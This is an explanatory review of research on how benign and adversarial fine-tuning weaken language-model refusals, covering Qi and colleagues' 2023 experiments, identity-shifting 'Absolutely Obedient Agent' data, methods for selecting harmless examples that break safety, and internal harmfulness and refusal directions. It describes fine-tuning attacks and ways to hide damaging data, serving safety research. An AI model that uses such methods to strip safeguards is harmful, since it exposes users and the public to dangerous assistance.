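# Do benign and adversarial fine-tuning erode language model safety by the same mechanism?

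## What is being compared when different training data weaken the same refusals?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large collection of writing. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including instructions for a fraud or a weapon. Further training on conversations turns it into an assistant. Part of that training is safety training, which teaches the model to refuse, meaning to decline and withhold help, when a user asks for something dangerous or illegal. A chat model that has completed safety training is called an aligned model.

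Companies and individual users often fine-tune an aligned model on their own data so that it does a particular job well or writes in a particular style. Afterward, the model may answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. This happens, as expected, when the new data consist of harmful requests with helpful answers, but it also happens when the data are ordinary instructions with nothing harmful in them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that filters for toxic content can catch the harmful examples but tend to miss the ordinary ones. The question is whether both kinds of data weaken refusals through the same change inside the model. This matters for repair, because a model that has lost its safety behavior needs different treatment from one in which something else overrides it.

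### Safety training, fine-tuning and scoring

Most current models go through several kinds of safety training. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair requests with the answers they want and adjust the model until those answers become likely. Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, describe the result of safety training as a choice between fulfilling a request and refusing it, plus a small stock of standard refusals. On their account, the dangerous knowledge from pretraining remains in the model, since a model can only fulfill a malicious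 request if it already has the knowledge to do so.

The later fine-tuning, the kind that weakens refusals, is nearly always supervised. Given training examples with a system prompt s (standing instructions that precede the conversation), a user request u and a target answer a, it looks for a change Δθ to the model's weights θ that minimizes

−Σ log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ),

in other words, a change that makes the target answers as probable as possible. Nothing in this formula refers to safety. The procedure is the same whether the answers solve algebra problems or explain how to launder money, and so any difference in mechanism has to come from the data or from the settings of the run.

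Full fine-tuning lets every weight in the network change. LoRA, a very common alternative that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA addition of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than one percent of the full matrix. This restricts the form of the change but does not by itself protect refusals.

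Researchers measure the damage by giving the model a fixed list of harmful requests and reporting the share it answers, called the harmful compliance rate (or, in many papers, the attack success rate). The simplest way to decide what counts as an answer is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every response without one as compliance. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of the errors this causes. One model, asked for a forum post promoting a "secret" betting strategy, wrote about responsible gambling instead, and the phrase search counted the post as compliance. Another response gave detailed help with smuggling but contained the word "illegal", so the search did not count it as compliance.

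They instead had another language model, GPT-4, use the provider's usage policy to grade each response from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (complete fulfillment of the harmful request). On 400 responses, GPT-4's chance-corrected agreement with human raters was 0.54 on the five-point scale and 0.79 when responses were classed only as harmful or not harmful, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) later refined the categories, using two judge models to sort responses into refusal, deflection, compliance and incoherent text. For the paper's LoRA models, the judges agreed on whether a response complied in 98.7% of cases.

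### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues were among the researchers who noticed that fine-tuning could undo safety training. Their study compared deliberate attacks with ordinary use, and most later work starts from it. They fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (through the company's paid fine-tuning service) and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on three kinds of data.

Explicit harmful fine-tuning used 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied. The requests came from a public red-teaming collection, a set of prompts that people wrote to provoke bad behavior. Identity-shifting fine-tuning used ten handwritten examples with no harmful content. A system prompt told the model that it was now AOA, an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". In half of the examples, the model affirmed this identity and promised never to judge an instruction. In the other half, it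 introduced itself as AOA in a fixed opening and then carried out a harmless instruction (explain gravity, write something funny about cats, make a simple pasta dish). Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten. In the literature, "adversarial fine-tuning" usually covers both explicit harmful and identity-shifting data.

The researchers used three standard datasets for benign fine-tuning: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a language model to discuss images. They removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly to imitate a user who takes no precautions.

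They then tested every model on 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the providers' policies prohibit. The table gives the harmfulness rate before and after fine-tuning. This rate is the share of responses with the top score of 5, which makes it a strict form of the harmful compliance rate. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training data | Examples | Epochs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
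|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit harmful | 10 | 5 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Explicit harmful | 50 | 5 | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| Explicit harmful | 100 | 5 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Identity-shifting | 10 | 3 | 0% → 7.3% | 0% → 54.2% |
| Identity-shifting | 10 | 5 | 0% → 49.1% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Identity-shifting | 10 | 10 | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | about 50,000 | 1 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
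| Dolly | 14,624 | 1 | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 80,000 | 1 | not run | 0% → 18.8% |

Adversarial data raised the rate far more per example than benign data did. Ten identity-shifting examples raised it by up to 87.3 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 points in Llama-2, while tens of thousands of benign examples raised it by between 11.5 and 26.3 points. The ten-example explicit attack on Llama-2 took five weight updates, compared with roughly 390 for one pass through Alpaca. Fine-tuning Llama-2 with LoRA gave similar results, with rates of 80.6% after explicit harmful data, 67.3% after identity-shifting data and 25.2% after Alpaca.

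The size of the difference is harder to determine, because the rows of the table differ in more than their data. For Llama-2, the attacks used a learning rate (the size of each update) two and a half times that of the benign runs, and much smaller batches. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on Alpaca at the attackers' learning rate and with batches of 16, the harmfulness rate was 46.4%, close to the rate after training on ten explicit harmful examples. The difference also depends on how the models are tested. On Qi and colleagues' own requests, scored by the GPT-4 judge, Llama-2's harmfulness rate was about five times as high after 100 harmful examples as after Alpaca (80.0% against 16.1%). On AdvBench, a public list of 520 requests, scored by phrase search, it was about eighteen times as high (95.6% against 5.2%). Unlike the other models, the identity-shifting models were tested with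 prompts that closely resembled their training, since each request came with the AOA system prompt and the words "AOA, execute my instruction". That framing was not enough on its own to produce harmful answers, as both original models scored 0% under the same system prompt.

Newer models have the same weakness. Cao and colleagues made 138 benign fine-tunes from eight such models, and 84 of the fine-tunes raised harmful compliance by at least ten points. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of up to 85.7% after only 100 benign examples, well within the range of the 2023 attacks. The effect of benign data is therefore not always small.

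Qi and colleagues suggested two causes for the benign case. The first was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it trains on something new. The second was a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, which an aligned model has to balance and which data that reward only helpful answers can upset. They tested neither suggestion, and their results don't fit either one cleanly. If forgetting were the only cause, more training on Alpaca should have raised the harmfulness rate, but in GPT-3.5 Turbo the rate fell from 31.8% after one epoch to 23.0% after five. The researchers attributed the fall to overfitting, which may have lowered the scores by making the harmful answers poorer. In both models and with every dataset, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were also more likely to succeed than others after benign fine-tuning.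 General forgetting would not obviously produce that pattern, but thin coverage of those categories in the original safety training might.

### Suppression and removal

The two suggestions correspond loosely to two states a model could end up in. In suppression, the safety behavior no longer appears, but what produced it is still in the model, and the behavior can be restored with little effort. In removal, what produced it is gone, and the model has to learn it again. A harmful compliance rate does not show which state a model is in.

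Suppose that an aligned model answers 2 of 100 harmful requests, and that two fine-tuned copies of it, A and B, each answer 60. In copy A, harmful and harmless requests still produce clearly different internal states, the long lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes a request. Adding a one-sentence safety reminder to the prompt lowers A's count from 60 to 15, and training on twenty examples of refusals brings it back to 2. In copy B, the states for harmful and harmless requests overlap. The reminder has almost no effect, and B needs 2,000 examples of refusals to get back to 2, about as many as a model that never had safety training. Copy A is a case of suppression and copy B of removal, but a user who saw only their answers would have no reason to prefer either.

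The idea that fine-tuning hides capabilities more than it deletes them goes back at least to Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They proposed that fine-tuning might slightly transform an unwanted capability, delete it, or amplify another capability that is used in its place. They tested this on small artificial models whose abilities they knew. In one task, a model that could count one letter in a string had to learn to count another. In some of the training data the two counts always differed by a fixed number, so the model could get the right answer by adding that number to the old count. Fine-tuning mostly produced thin additions of this kind, which Jain and colleagues call wrappers. Pruning a few weights or neurons often restored the old behavior, as did brief retraining.

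Their result suggests that safety training is itself a wrapper over abilities from pretraining, and that later fine-tuning may remove it. The safety behavior would then be gone, while the underlying abilities survive. We therefore need to specify what has been suppressed or removed. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) divides refusal into three stages: the model recognizes that a request is harmful, begins its answer in a refusing tone, and then completes the refusal without slipping into help. A third copy of the invented model, C, might still recognize harmful requests yet need 2,000 examples before it refuses them again. Its internal states would suggest suppression and the number of examples needed to retrain it would suggest removal, and both conclusions would be correct because they concern different stages.

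Researchers who study unlearning, where developers try to make a model lose dangerous knowledge, face the same problem of definition. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, counts an ability as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger brings it back without any change to the weights, and as erased if none does. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tests for erasure by retraining the model, and finds that this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining that several methods had supposedly unlearned. The same ability could easily count as erased by Dingeto's criterion and concealed by the retraining test. For refusals, easy recovery of either kind is evidence of suppression, but "easy" needs a standard of comparison, and the natural one is how much training it takes to teach refusal to a comparable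 model that never had it.

Restoring safe answers with a prompt is weaker evidence than it seems that a model's safety mechanisms survived further training. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) studied models that had become less safe through training in long chains of reasoning. With one safety prompt, a reasoning model derived from Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 1% of AdvBench requests, down from 29%, and they concluded that its safety mechanisms were masked but still present. But Li and Kim observed that a few words of refusal after a harmful request can lead even an unaligned model to answer safely, so recovery by prompt may show only that the model follows the prompt. A second experiment by Li, Si and colleagues provides better evidence. Pruning neurons associated with reasoning made the models safer, while random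 pruning made no difference.

Measurements of a model's internal states also need careful interpretation. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that a model's output and the information in its internal states depend on different components, so training can suppress the output without removing the information. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of very small networks, recommends distinguishing a signal's strength from how well it discriminates between inputs. A signal for "harmful request" might shrink to a third of its former size and still separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, but the rest of the network might not be able to act on a signal that weak.

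### In what sense "the same"?

Two fine-tuned models can be similar at one level of analysis and different at another, and much of the apparent disagreement in this literature arises because researchers compare models at different levels.

Researchers can compare the training signal, meaning what the data train the model to do. Explicitly harmful data train it to answer instead of refusing, and so do harmless requests that sound dangerous when they are paired with normal answers. Researchers can also compare which weights changed and whether safety depends on them. Li and Kim made this second comparison by sorting the units of Llama-2-7B-Chat into those that serve safety, usefulness, both or neither. They found that fine-tuning on Dolly converted units that had contributed to safety into units that serve usefulness.

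Internal representations need a separate comparison from weights, because very different weights can compute similar states, and a small change in the weights can redirect an otherwise intact state. Studies usually test whether the model still represents harmful and harmless requests differently, and where in the network or the text that difference disappears. Comparisons of output behavior cover the rate of harmful compliance and finer features, such as which categories of harmful request the model answers and whether it goes on refusing once it begins to refuse. The last level of comparison is ease of recovery, meaning how many examples or training steps it takes to restore refusals.

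Evidence that two fine-tuning runs match at one of these levels does not show that they match at the others. The same training signal could change two models differently if one run lasts a hundred times as long as the other. Two models could also take equal effort to restore refusals even if different parts of the network had changed.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis under test is that benign fine-tuning suppresses safety behavior and adversarial fine-tuning removes more of it. It has some intuitive appeal because benign data contain no harmful requests, so training on them should do little to make the model unlearn what a harmful request is, whereas explicitly harmful data train directly against the refusal. Guo and colleagues argue for the benign half of the hypothesis, saying that safety training mainly routes harmful requests toward a refusal at the output, and that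 benign data disrupt this routing while the internal representation of harm survives. If the whole hypothesis is right, then among models that comply equally often with harmful requests, those with benign training should keep a clearer internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests and need less retraining to regain their refusals. The comparison has to hold compliance equal because adversarial runs usually do more damage overall, which could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in mechanism.

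Qi and colleagues proposed forgetting as one of two causes in the *benign* case, and forgetting would be closer to removal. The hypothesis reverses what one might have expected from the earliest explanation.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues most clearly for the rival view that there is a single mechanism. It holds that harmful data and the benign data that damage safety both teach the model to replace refusal with compliance, and differ only in the requests on which the model learns this. If the model learns it generally enough, it will also comply with harmful requests that never appeared in training. If this view is right, the differences between benign and adversarial models should shrink or vanish when training pushes both equally strongly toward compliance. The account fits best where the aligned model was at first inclined to refuse the benign requests.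 It less clearly explains the effect of ordinary Alpaca instructions that the model was always willing to follow.

The other rival explanation is that there are several mechanisms, but they don't divide along the line between benign and adversarial data. Leong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on either ten explicit harmful examples or ten identity-shifting (AOA) examples. Both attacks raised the average harmfulness score to about 4.5 out of 5, but only the explicit harmful data did much damage to the model's internal recognition of harmful requests. The study tested one small model from 2023 and had no benign group for comparison. Still, it raises the possibility that identity-shifting data, though adversarial, have more in common with benign data such as Alpaca than with explicit harmful examples. An experiment whose only attack uses explicit harmful data could not detect this,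 and might show a clean split between benign and adversarial fine-tuning that would disappear if a second kind of attack were included.

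## Is there a clear line between benign and adversarial training data?

Researchers comparing benign and adversarial fine-tuning could classify the data by content (whether the requests or answers are harmful), by the trainer's intent, or by the training's effect on the model. Published labels conflict. Wang and colleagues class identity-shifting data, which teach a model to be an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" (AOA), as benign because a content filter flags little of the text, but Qi and colleagues designed these data as an attack. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, a study of how safety training data affect later damage, lists 100 harmless Alpaca examples under "harmful tasks" because training on them weakens refusals.

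### Sorting by content

Harmful content is the easiest to screen for, since a provider can run every uploaded example through a classifier. But the identity-shifting examples of 2023 already passed such screening. Wang and colleagues checked several datasets with Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text. It flagged 100% of a set of harmful requests with complying answers, 5.0% of the AOA data, 0.6% of a cleaned version of Alpaca, and none of a dataset the researchers built specifically to weaken refusals.

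In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content filter Llama Guard could predict which training examples would damage a model's safety. They used it to rank the examples in Dolly by how unsafe it rated them, then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B separately on the 1,000 rated most unsafe and the 1,000 rated safest. The model answered 82.5% of the harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 benchmark after training on the most unsafe examples and 66.8% after training on the safest, compared with 37.0% after training on 1,000 random ones. The ranking worked better on Alpaca, where the figure was 18.8% for the safest-rated examples and 36.8% for random ones. Passing a content filter is therefore weak evidence that a dataset will not reduce a model's refusals of harmful requests.

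### Finding the damaging examples in harmless data

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked why some harmless examples do more damage than others. Their main method compares gradients. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss on example z, which is high when a model with weights θ finds the target answer improbable. The gradient g(z) = ∇ℓ(z; θ) lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. One step of training on z, with learning rate η, changes the weights by −η g(z). To a first approximation, this step lowers the loss on another example h by

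ℓ(h; θ) − ℓ(h; θ′) ≈ η ⟨g(z), g(h)⟩,

where θ′ denotes the weights after the step and the angle brackets denote an inner product (multiply the two lists number by number and add the results). Suppose that z asks for tips on packing a suitcase, and h is a harmful request with an answer that complies. If the inner product is positive, learning to give the packing tips also makes the harmful answer slightly more likely.

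He and colleagues computed the gradients on the first ten tokens of each answer and scaled them to equal length, because unscaled gradients favored short answers. They then scored each harmless example by

S(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩.

g_harm is the average gradient over ten harmful requests with complying answers, and g_safe is the average over the same requests with safe answers. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples gave a harmful compliance rate of 66.5%, compared with 13.0% for 100 random Alpaca examples and 65.8% for 100 explicitly harmful examples. With Dolly, the rate was 53.3% for the selected examples and 8.2% for random ones.

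Ranking examples by similarity to harmful data alone did not separate the damaging ones from the rest. When He and colleagues dropped the g_safe term, the 100 Alpaca examples least similar to the harmful ones gave 53.1%, more than the 46.6% from the most similar. With both terms, the lowest-ranked examples gave only 3.8%. Since both averages use the same requests, subtracting one from the other should cancel much of the topic and leave the difference between complying and refusing. Damaging examples may therefore resemble harmful data in pushing the model toward compliance, whatever their subject.

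A second method from the same paper, which takes less compute, compares the model's internal states at the last token of each answer and picks the harmless examples closest to harmful ones. It did slightly better than gradients on Alpaca (71.0%) but much worse on Dolly (31.8%). On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the examples most similar to harmful data gave only 18.3%, while the least similar gave 47.3%.

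Later methods selected benign examples without using harmful ones. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) ranked each example by the inner product of its gradient with itself. This value is large when training on the example would change the model a lot, which is a common sign of an outlier. Over 90% of the top-ranked examples had very short answers, and models trained on such examples gave harmful replies too short to be very useful, so the researchers added a correction for length. Fine-tuning on 100 Dolly examples chosen with this correction raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average harmfulness score to 3.71 out of 5. Explicitly harmful examples raised it to 3.55, while random Dolly examples left it at 1.21.

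*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse* sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters of examples that produce similar internal states, then trained the same model on 100 examples from a cluster of list-style answers. The harmfulness rate reached 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for 100 examples chosen by their similarity to harmful data. The paper's explanation is that a model fits very uniform data narrowly, which weakens its earlier safety training. But the paper picked the cluster for its list format, so the Alpaca comparison cannot separate the effect of uniformity from that of format.

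Other researchers have tried to score the risk of every example, not just pick out the worst. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* compares the weight change an example would cause with two reference changes, one from training on harmful answers and one from safety training. The risk score is how closely the example's change aligns with the harmful one minus how closely it aligns with the safe one. DataShield, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the model's internal states instead. To find a compliance direction, they averaged the states over answers that comply with harmful requests and subtracted the average over refusals of the same requests. They then scored each training example by how much further its answer lies in this direction than the model's own answer to the same prompt.

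DataShield's scores separated the Dolly examples very well by their effect on safety. Llama-3-8B answered 12.8% of DirectHarm4 requests before fine-tuning, 91.0% after fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, and 2.0% after fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring. Harmless data can evidently make a model refuse more as well as less. But the risk extended beyond the highest-scoring examples. Fine-tuning on 10,000 Dolly examples raised the rate to 79.0%, and removing the highest-scoring fifth lowered it only to 60.0%.

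The selected examples have no single format in common. He et al. found many lists and math problems, Guan et al. initially found very short answers, and Zhang et al. found open-ended questions with longer answers. Each scoring method probably favors certain formats for reasons specific to that method, so it is risky to infer a mechanism from what the top-ranked examples look like.

### Is conflict with safety necessary?

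Gradient methods suggest that benign fine-tuning may erode safety through what researchers call gradient conflict, in which a few outlying examples push the weights against the changes that safety training made. If so, a dataset without those examples should be safe to use.

Guo and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of it that they had given extra safety training. They fine-tuned all the weights of each model on the 100 Alpaca examples that appeared to conflict least with safety, selected either by gradient similarity, following He and colleagues, or by Guan and colleagues' outlier method. Before fine-tuning, the standard model answered 6.2% of harmful requests and the other two answered none. The table gives the rates after fine-tuning.

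| Model | 100 random examples | Least conflict, by gradient similarity | Least conflict, by outlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

In five of the six comparisons, the selected examples did less damage than random ones, but the rate never fell below 52%. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict is sufficient but not necessary for safety to collapse. Choosing strongly conflicting examples is enough to break a model's refusals, at least with the models and settings in these studies, but leaving them out only reduces the damage. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to a general drift of the weights. That would fit another of their results, in which the standard model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge,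 fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on 100 random Alpaca examples.

The case against necessity is weaker than the table suggests. Guo et al. describe a gradient ranking that measures only similarity to harmful data. He et al. had found that this one-sided ranking fails, and their lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave a rate of 53.1%, almost the same as those in the table. When they included the safe answers in the ranking, the lowest-ranked examples gave 3.8%, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs that Guo et al. used, though on an older model. The outlier score measures how strongly an example would change the model, without reference to safety. DataShield's lowest-scoring examples also left refusals intact or strengthened them in nearly every test, although those runs used LoRA.

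Guo and colleagues' experiment counts against the idea that a few examples resembling harmful data cause all the safety damage from benign fine-tuning. It doesn't show whether harmless data that doesn't push the model toward compliance would have the same effect.

### Sorting by intent

The trainer's intent is not an input to training. An attacker might search through gradients to find 100 damaging list-style examples, and a company that prefers answers in lists might write the same 100 by hand. If both used them in the same way, they would end up with the same model. Ordinary data can cause this kind of accidental damage. When He et al. rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, harmful compliance after training rose from 13.0% to 55.5%.

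Intent matters to a provider because an attacker will look for the most damaging examples and hide them among others. Guan and colleagues found that their selected examples noticeably increased harmfulness even when they made up 1% of a 2,000-example dataset.

This search for damaging data also complicates comparisons between benign and adversarial fine-tuning. In most experiments, researchers design or choose the adversarial examples to do damage, while the benign examples are a random sample or a whole dataset. Some of the difference in damage per example may therefore come from selection rather than harmful content. The Alpaca results from He et al. fit this explanation, since the gap between harmless and explicitly harmful data closed once they selected the harmless examples too.

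### Sorting by effect

Researchers could instead call data adversarial whenever training on it weakens refusals. That would make part of the comparison circular, because adversarial data would do more damage by definition. The same dataset could also count as adversarial for one model and benign for another.

Cao and colleagues used five ordinary datasets in their study of 138 fine-tuned models. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming) are instruction-style datasets, with varied requests and free-form answers. GSM8K and MedQA (medical exam questions) are task-style datasets, each with one narrow kind of problem. The researchers trained seven chat models on each dataset with LoRA, using three random seeds per model, for a total of 21 runs per dataset. Harmful compliance rose by at least ten points in all 21 Alpaca runs, 18 of the Dolly runs and 15 of the Code-Alpaca runs. The median rise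 was 22 points for both Alpaca and Dolly, and 15 for Code-Alpaca. Llama-3.1-8B began to explain how to rob a bank after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused after the same amount of training on GSM8K.

Harmful compliance in the task-style runs stayed within a few points of the original models' levels, except in OLMo-2-13B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, where training on GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points. This happened with all three seeds, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. But in 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs were above the ten-point threshold and others below it, so the label depended on the seed. The 40 combinations include an eighth model that the researchers trained in the same way.

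Math data looked much more dangerous in the earlier work by He and colleagues, who trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random GSM8K examples and measured 41.0% harmful compliance. That was about three times the rate after training on 100 random Alpaca examples, although the results varied widely between runs. Their model was older, and they trained all of its weights. Cao and colleagues also trained all the weights of two models, but only on instruction-style data, so their results do not show whether the model or the training method explains the disagreement.

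The language of the examples can also change the outcome. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 harmless examples in English, checked them by hand, translated them into eight other languages and used each version to fine-tune six small models. The English version barely changed how often Gemma-3-4B answered harmful requests in English, but after training on the Portuguese version, the model answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Qwen3-0.6B became less compliant with harmful requests after training in almost every language, but it also answered fewer harmless ones, so its general quality may simply have declined. A label based on effect would therefore depend on the language of the training data, the language of the test and the model, even when the content is this closely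 matched.

The effect of fine-tuning data on safety also depends on the model's earlier safety training, which most users know nothing about. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse* built chat models from base versions of Llama-2, which have had no safety training. It gave each model 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, chosen to be similar or dissimilar to the data later used for fine-tuning. In most comparisons, similar safety data gave weaker protection. For example, after learning to summarize chat conversations, the 13-billion-parameter model with 5,000 similar safety examples gave harmful answers to 80.3% of test requests, against 70.0% for the one with dissimilar examples. Part of this gap existed before fine-tuning, when the models with similar safety data had an average harmfulness rate of 16.7%, compared with 10.3% for those with dissimilar data.

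The pattern also held when the later data were explicitly harmful (80.7% against 76.3% in the same model), although the 7-billion-parameter model with 5,000 safety examples showed a small difference in the opposite direction. So similarity to the original safety data seems to affect the damage from both benign and adversarial data. The proposed reason is that safety behavior learned from a narrow range of examples breaks easily when new training covers the same range.

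### When answering harmless questions spreads to harmful ones

Wang and colleagues set aside all three labels and ask whether an example trains the model to comply where it would have refused. Aligned models refuse some harmless requests, often because the wording sounds dangerous, as when a programmer asks how to "kill" a running process. Training on helpful answers to such requests corrects this mistake, but the correction can spread to requests that the model was right to refuse. Wang and colleagues call this safety offset learning.

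Fine-tuning a model to answer harmless requests that it initially refuses can also make it answer harmful ones. In one set of experiments, this happened only when the model refused the harmless requests often enough before training and the requests shared no superficial feature that would let it learn a narrow exception. To separate the two conditions, the researchers added safety-related words to harmless instructions, kept the original helpful answers and varied where the words appeared. When the words were in a block at the end, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the instructions before training but answered only 5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench afterward. When the same words were scattered through the text, it refused 91% of the instructions before training and answered 69% of the harmful requests afterward. When the scattered words caused only 33% refusals before training, it answered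 11% of the harmful requests afterward.

Wang and colleagues infer that a model can learn to ignore words in a predictable place, whereas scattered words make it less likely to refuse in general. Their explanation fits the results, but they cannot yet predict whether a given dataset offers this shortcut. Each result also comes from a single run and was scored by phrase search, which can overstate the harm.

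A more tightly controlled experiment supports the condition about initial refusals. The researchers took 100 harmless examples and reworded the requests in four ways that made Llama-3.1-8B increasingly likely to refuse. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions. After the model was trained on each version, a judge model gave its responses to AdvBench average harmfulness scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 out of 5, compared with 1.00 for the original wording. Because the training answers and the amount of training were the same throughout, the difference must come from the requests.

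The main dataset, which used the same kind of rewording on more examples, raised Llama-3.1-8B's score to 2.82. The model refused ordinary harmless instructions about as often as before, so its behavior had not collapsed in general. Whether such data count as benign depends on whether they are judged by their harmless content or their harmful effect. A developer who wanted a model to stop refusing innocent questions might collect similar data in good faith. However, the researchers optimized their rewording to provoke refusals, so data collected in the ordinary way may do less damage.

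Identity-shifting data had almost no effect in the same tests, with a score of 1.00 for Llama-3.1-8B. Newer models may resist this attack better, or the attack may depend on the AOA system prompt that Qi and colleagues placed before every test request. Explicit harmful data raised the score to 4.64, far above the reworded harmless requests. Harmful content may have an additional effect, but the explicit data also required a larger change, because the model had initially refused 98% of the explicit harmful requests and only 34% of the reworded ones in the main dataset. The reworded version with an 88% initial refusal rate was a closer match and still reached only 2.03, though it had just 100 training examples.

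Ordinary instructions are the hardest case for this account. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 2% of 100 selected Alpaca examples, so there were almost no refusals to replace with compliance. Yet in Cao and colleagues' runs, instruction-style data raised the same model's harmful compliance from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%. Wang and colleagues saw much less damage from their cleaned version of Alpaca, with a score of 1.13, and it is unclear why the two studies differ so much. If a change from refusal to compliance explains Cao and colleagues' results, training must have weakened a tendency to refuse that was already too weak to show in the model's answers. Wang and colleagues' dataset shows that such tendencies can exist, because even when a reworded request drew no refusal, the rewording had almost always made a standard refusal sentence more probable. Measuring that probability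 on plain Alpaca requests before and after training would test whether ordinary data weakens a hidden tendency to refuse.

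## Does the fine-tuned model still recognize a harmful request?

If benign data only suppress safety behavior while adversarial data remove more of it, a model should still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after benign fine-tuning, but less well after adversarial fine-tuning. Researchers have tested this by reading models' internal states, and their results depend heavily on which position in the prompt they read.

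### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Before a chat model receives a request, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. For every token, each layer of the network computes a hidden state that can reflect that token and everything before it. The request token is the last token of the user's request, so its hidden states are the first that can reflect the whole request. The template token is the last token of the template, where the network computes the first token of its answer.

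In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied these two tokens in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They had noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often when the closing part of the template was missing, which suggested that refusal forms there. To see what each token encodes, they recorded its hidden states for harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. The hidden states formed two clusters, but harmfulness and refusal coincide in these cases, so the clusters alone cannot show which of the two a token encodes.

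At the request token, harmful requests that the model had wrongly answered lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it had wrongly refused lay closer to the harmless one. At the template token, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them.

The difference between the centers of two clusters defines a direction in the space of hidden states. Zhao and colleagues compared a harmfulness direction, taken from the request token, with the refusal direction, taken from the tokens just before the answer. They report that the cosine similarity of the two in Llama 2 was only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding either direction to a model's hidden states, a technique called steering, makes the model refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers asked the model after each request whether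 the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No".

When asked whether a request to bake a cake is harmful, an unmodified model answers "No". Steering it along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally did not change it. For a request to build a bomb, steering along the refusal direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment of the request, whereas the refusal direction mostly produces the language of refusal. A reader of an online summary objected that answering "No" to a question is different from refusing to answer it. Zhao and colleagues accepted that the refusal direction may work at this shallow level, by making typical refusal words more likely.

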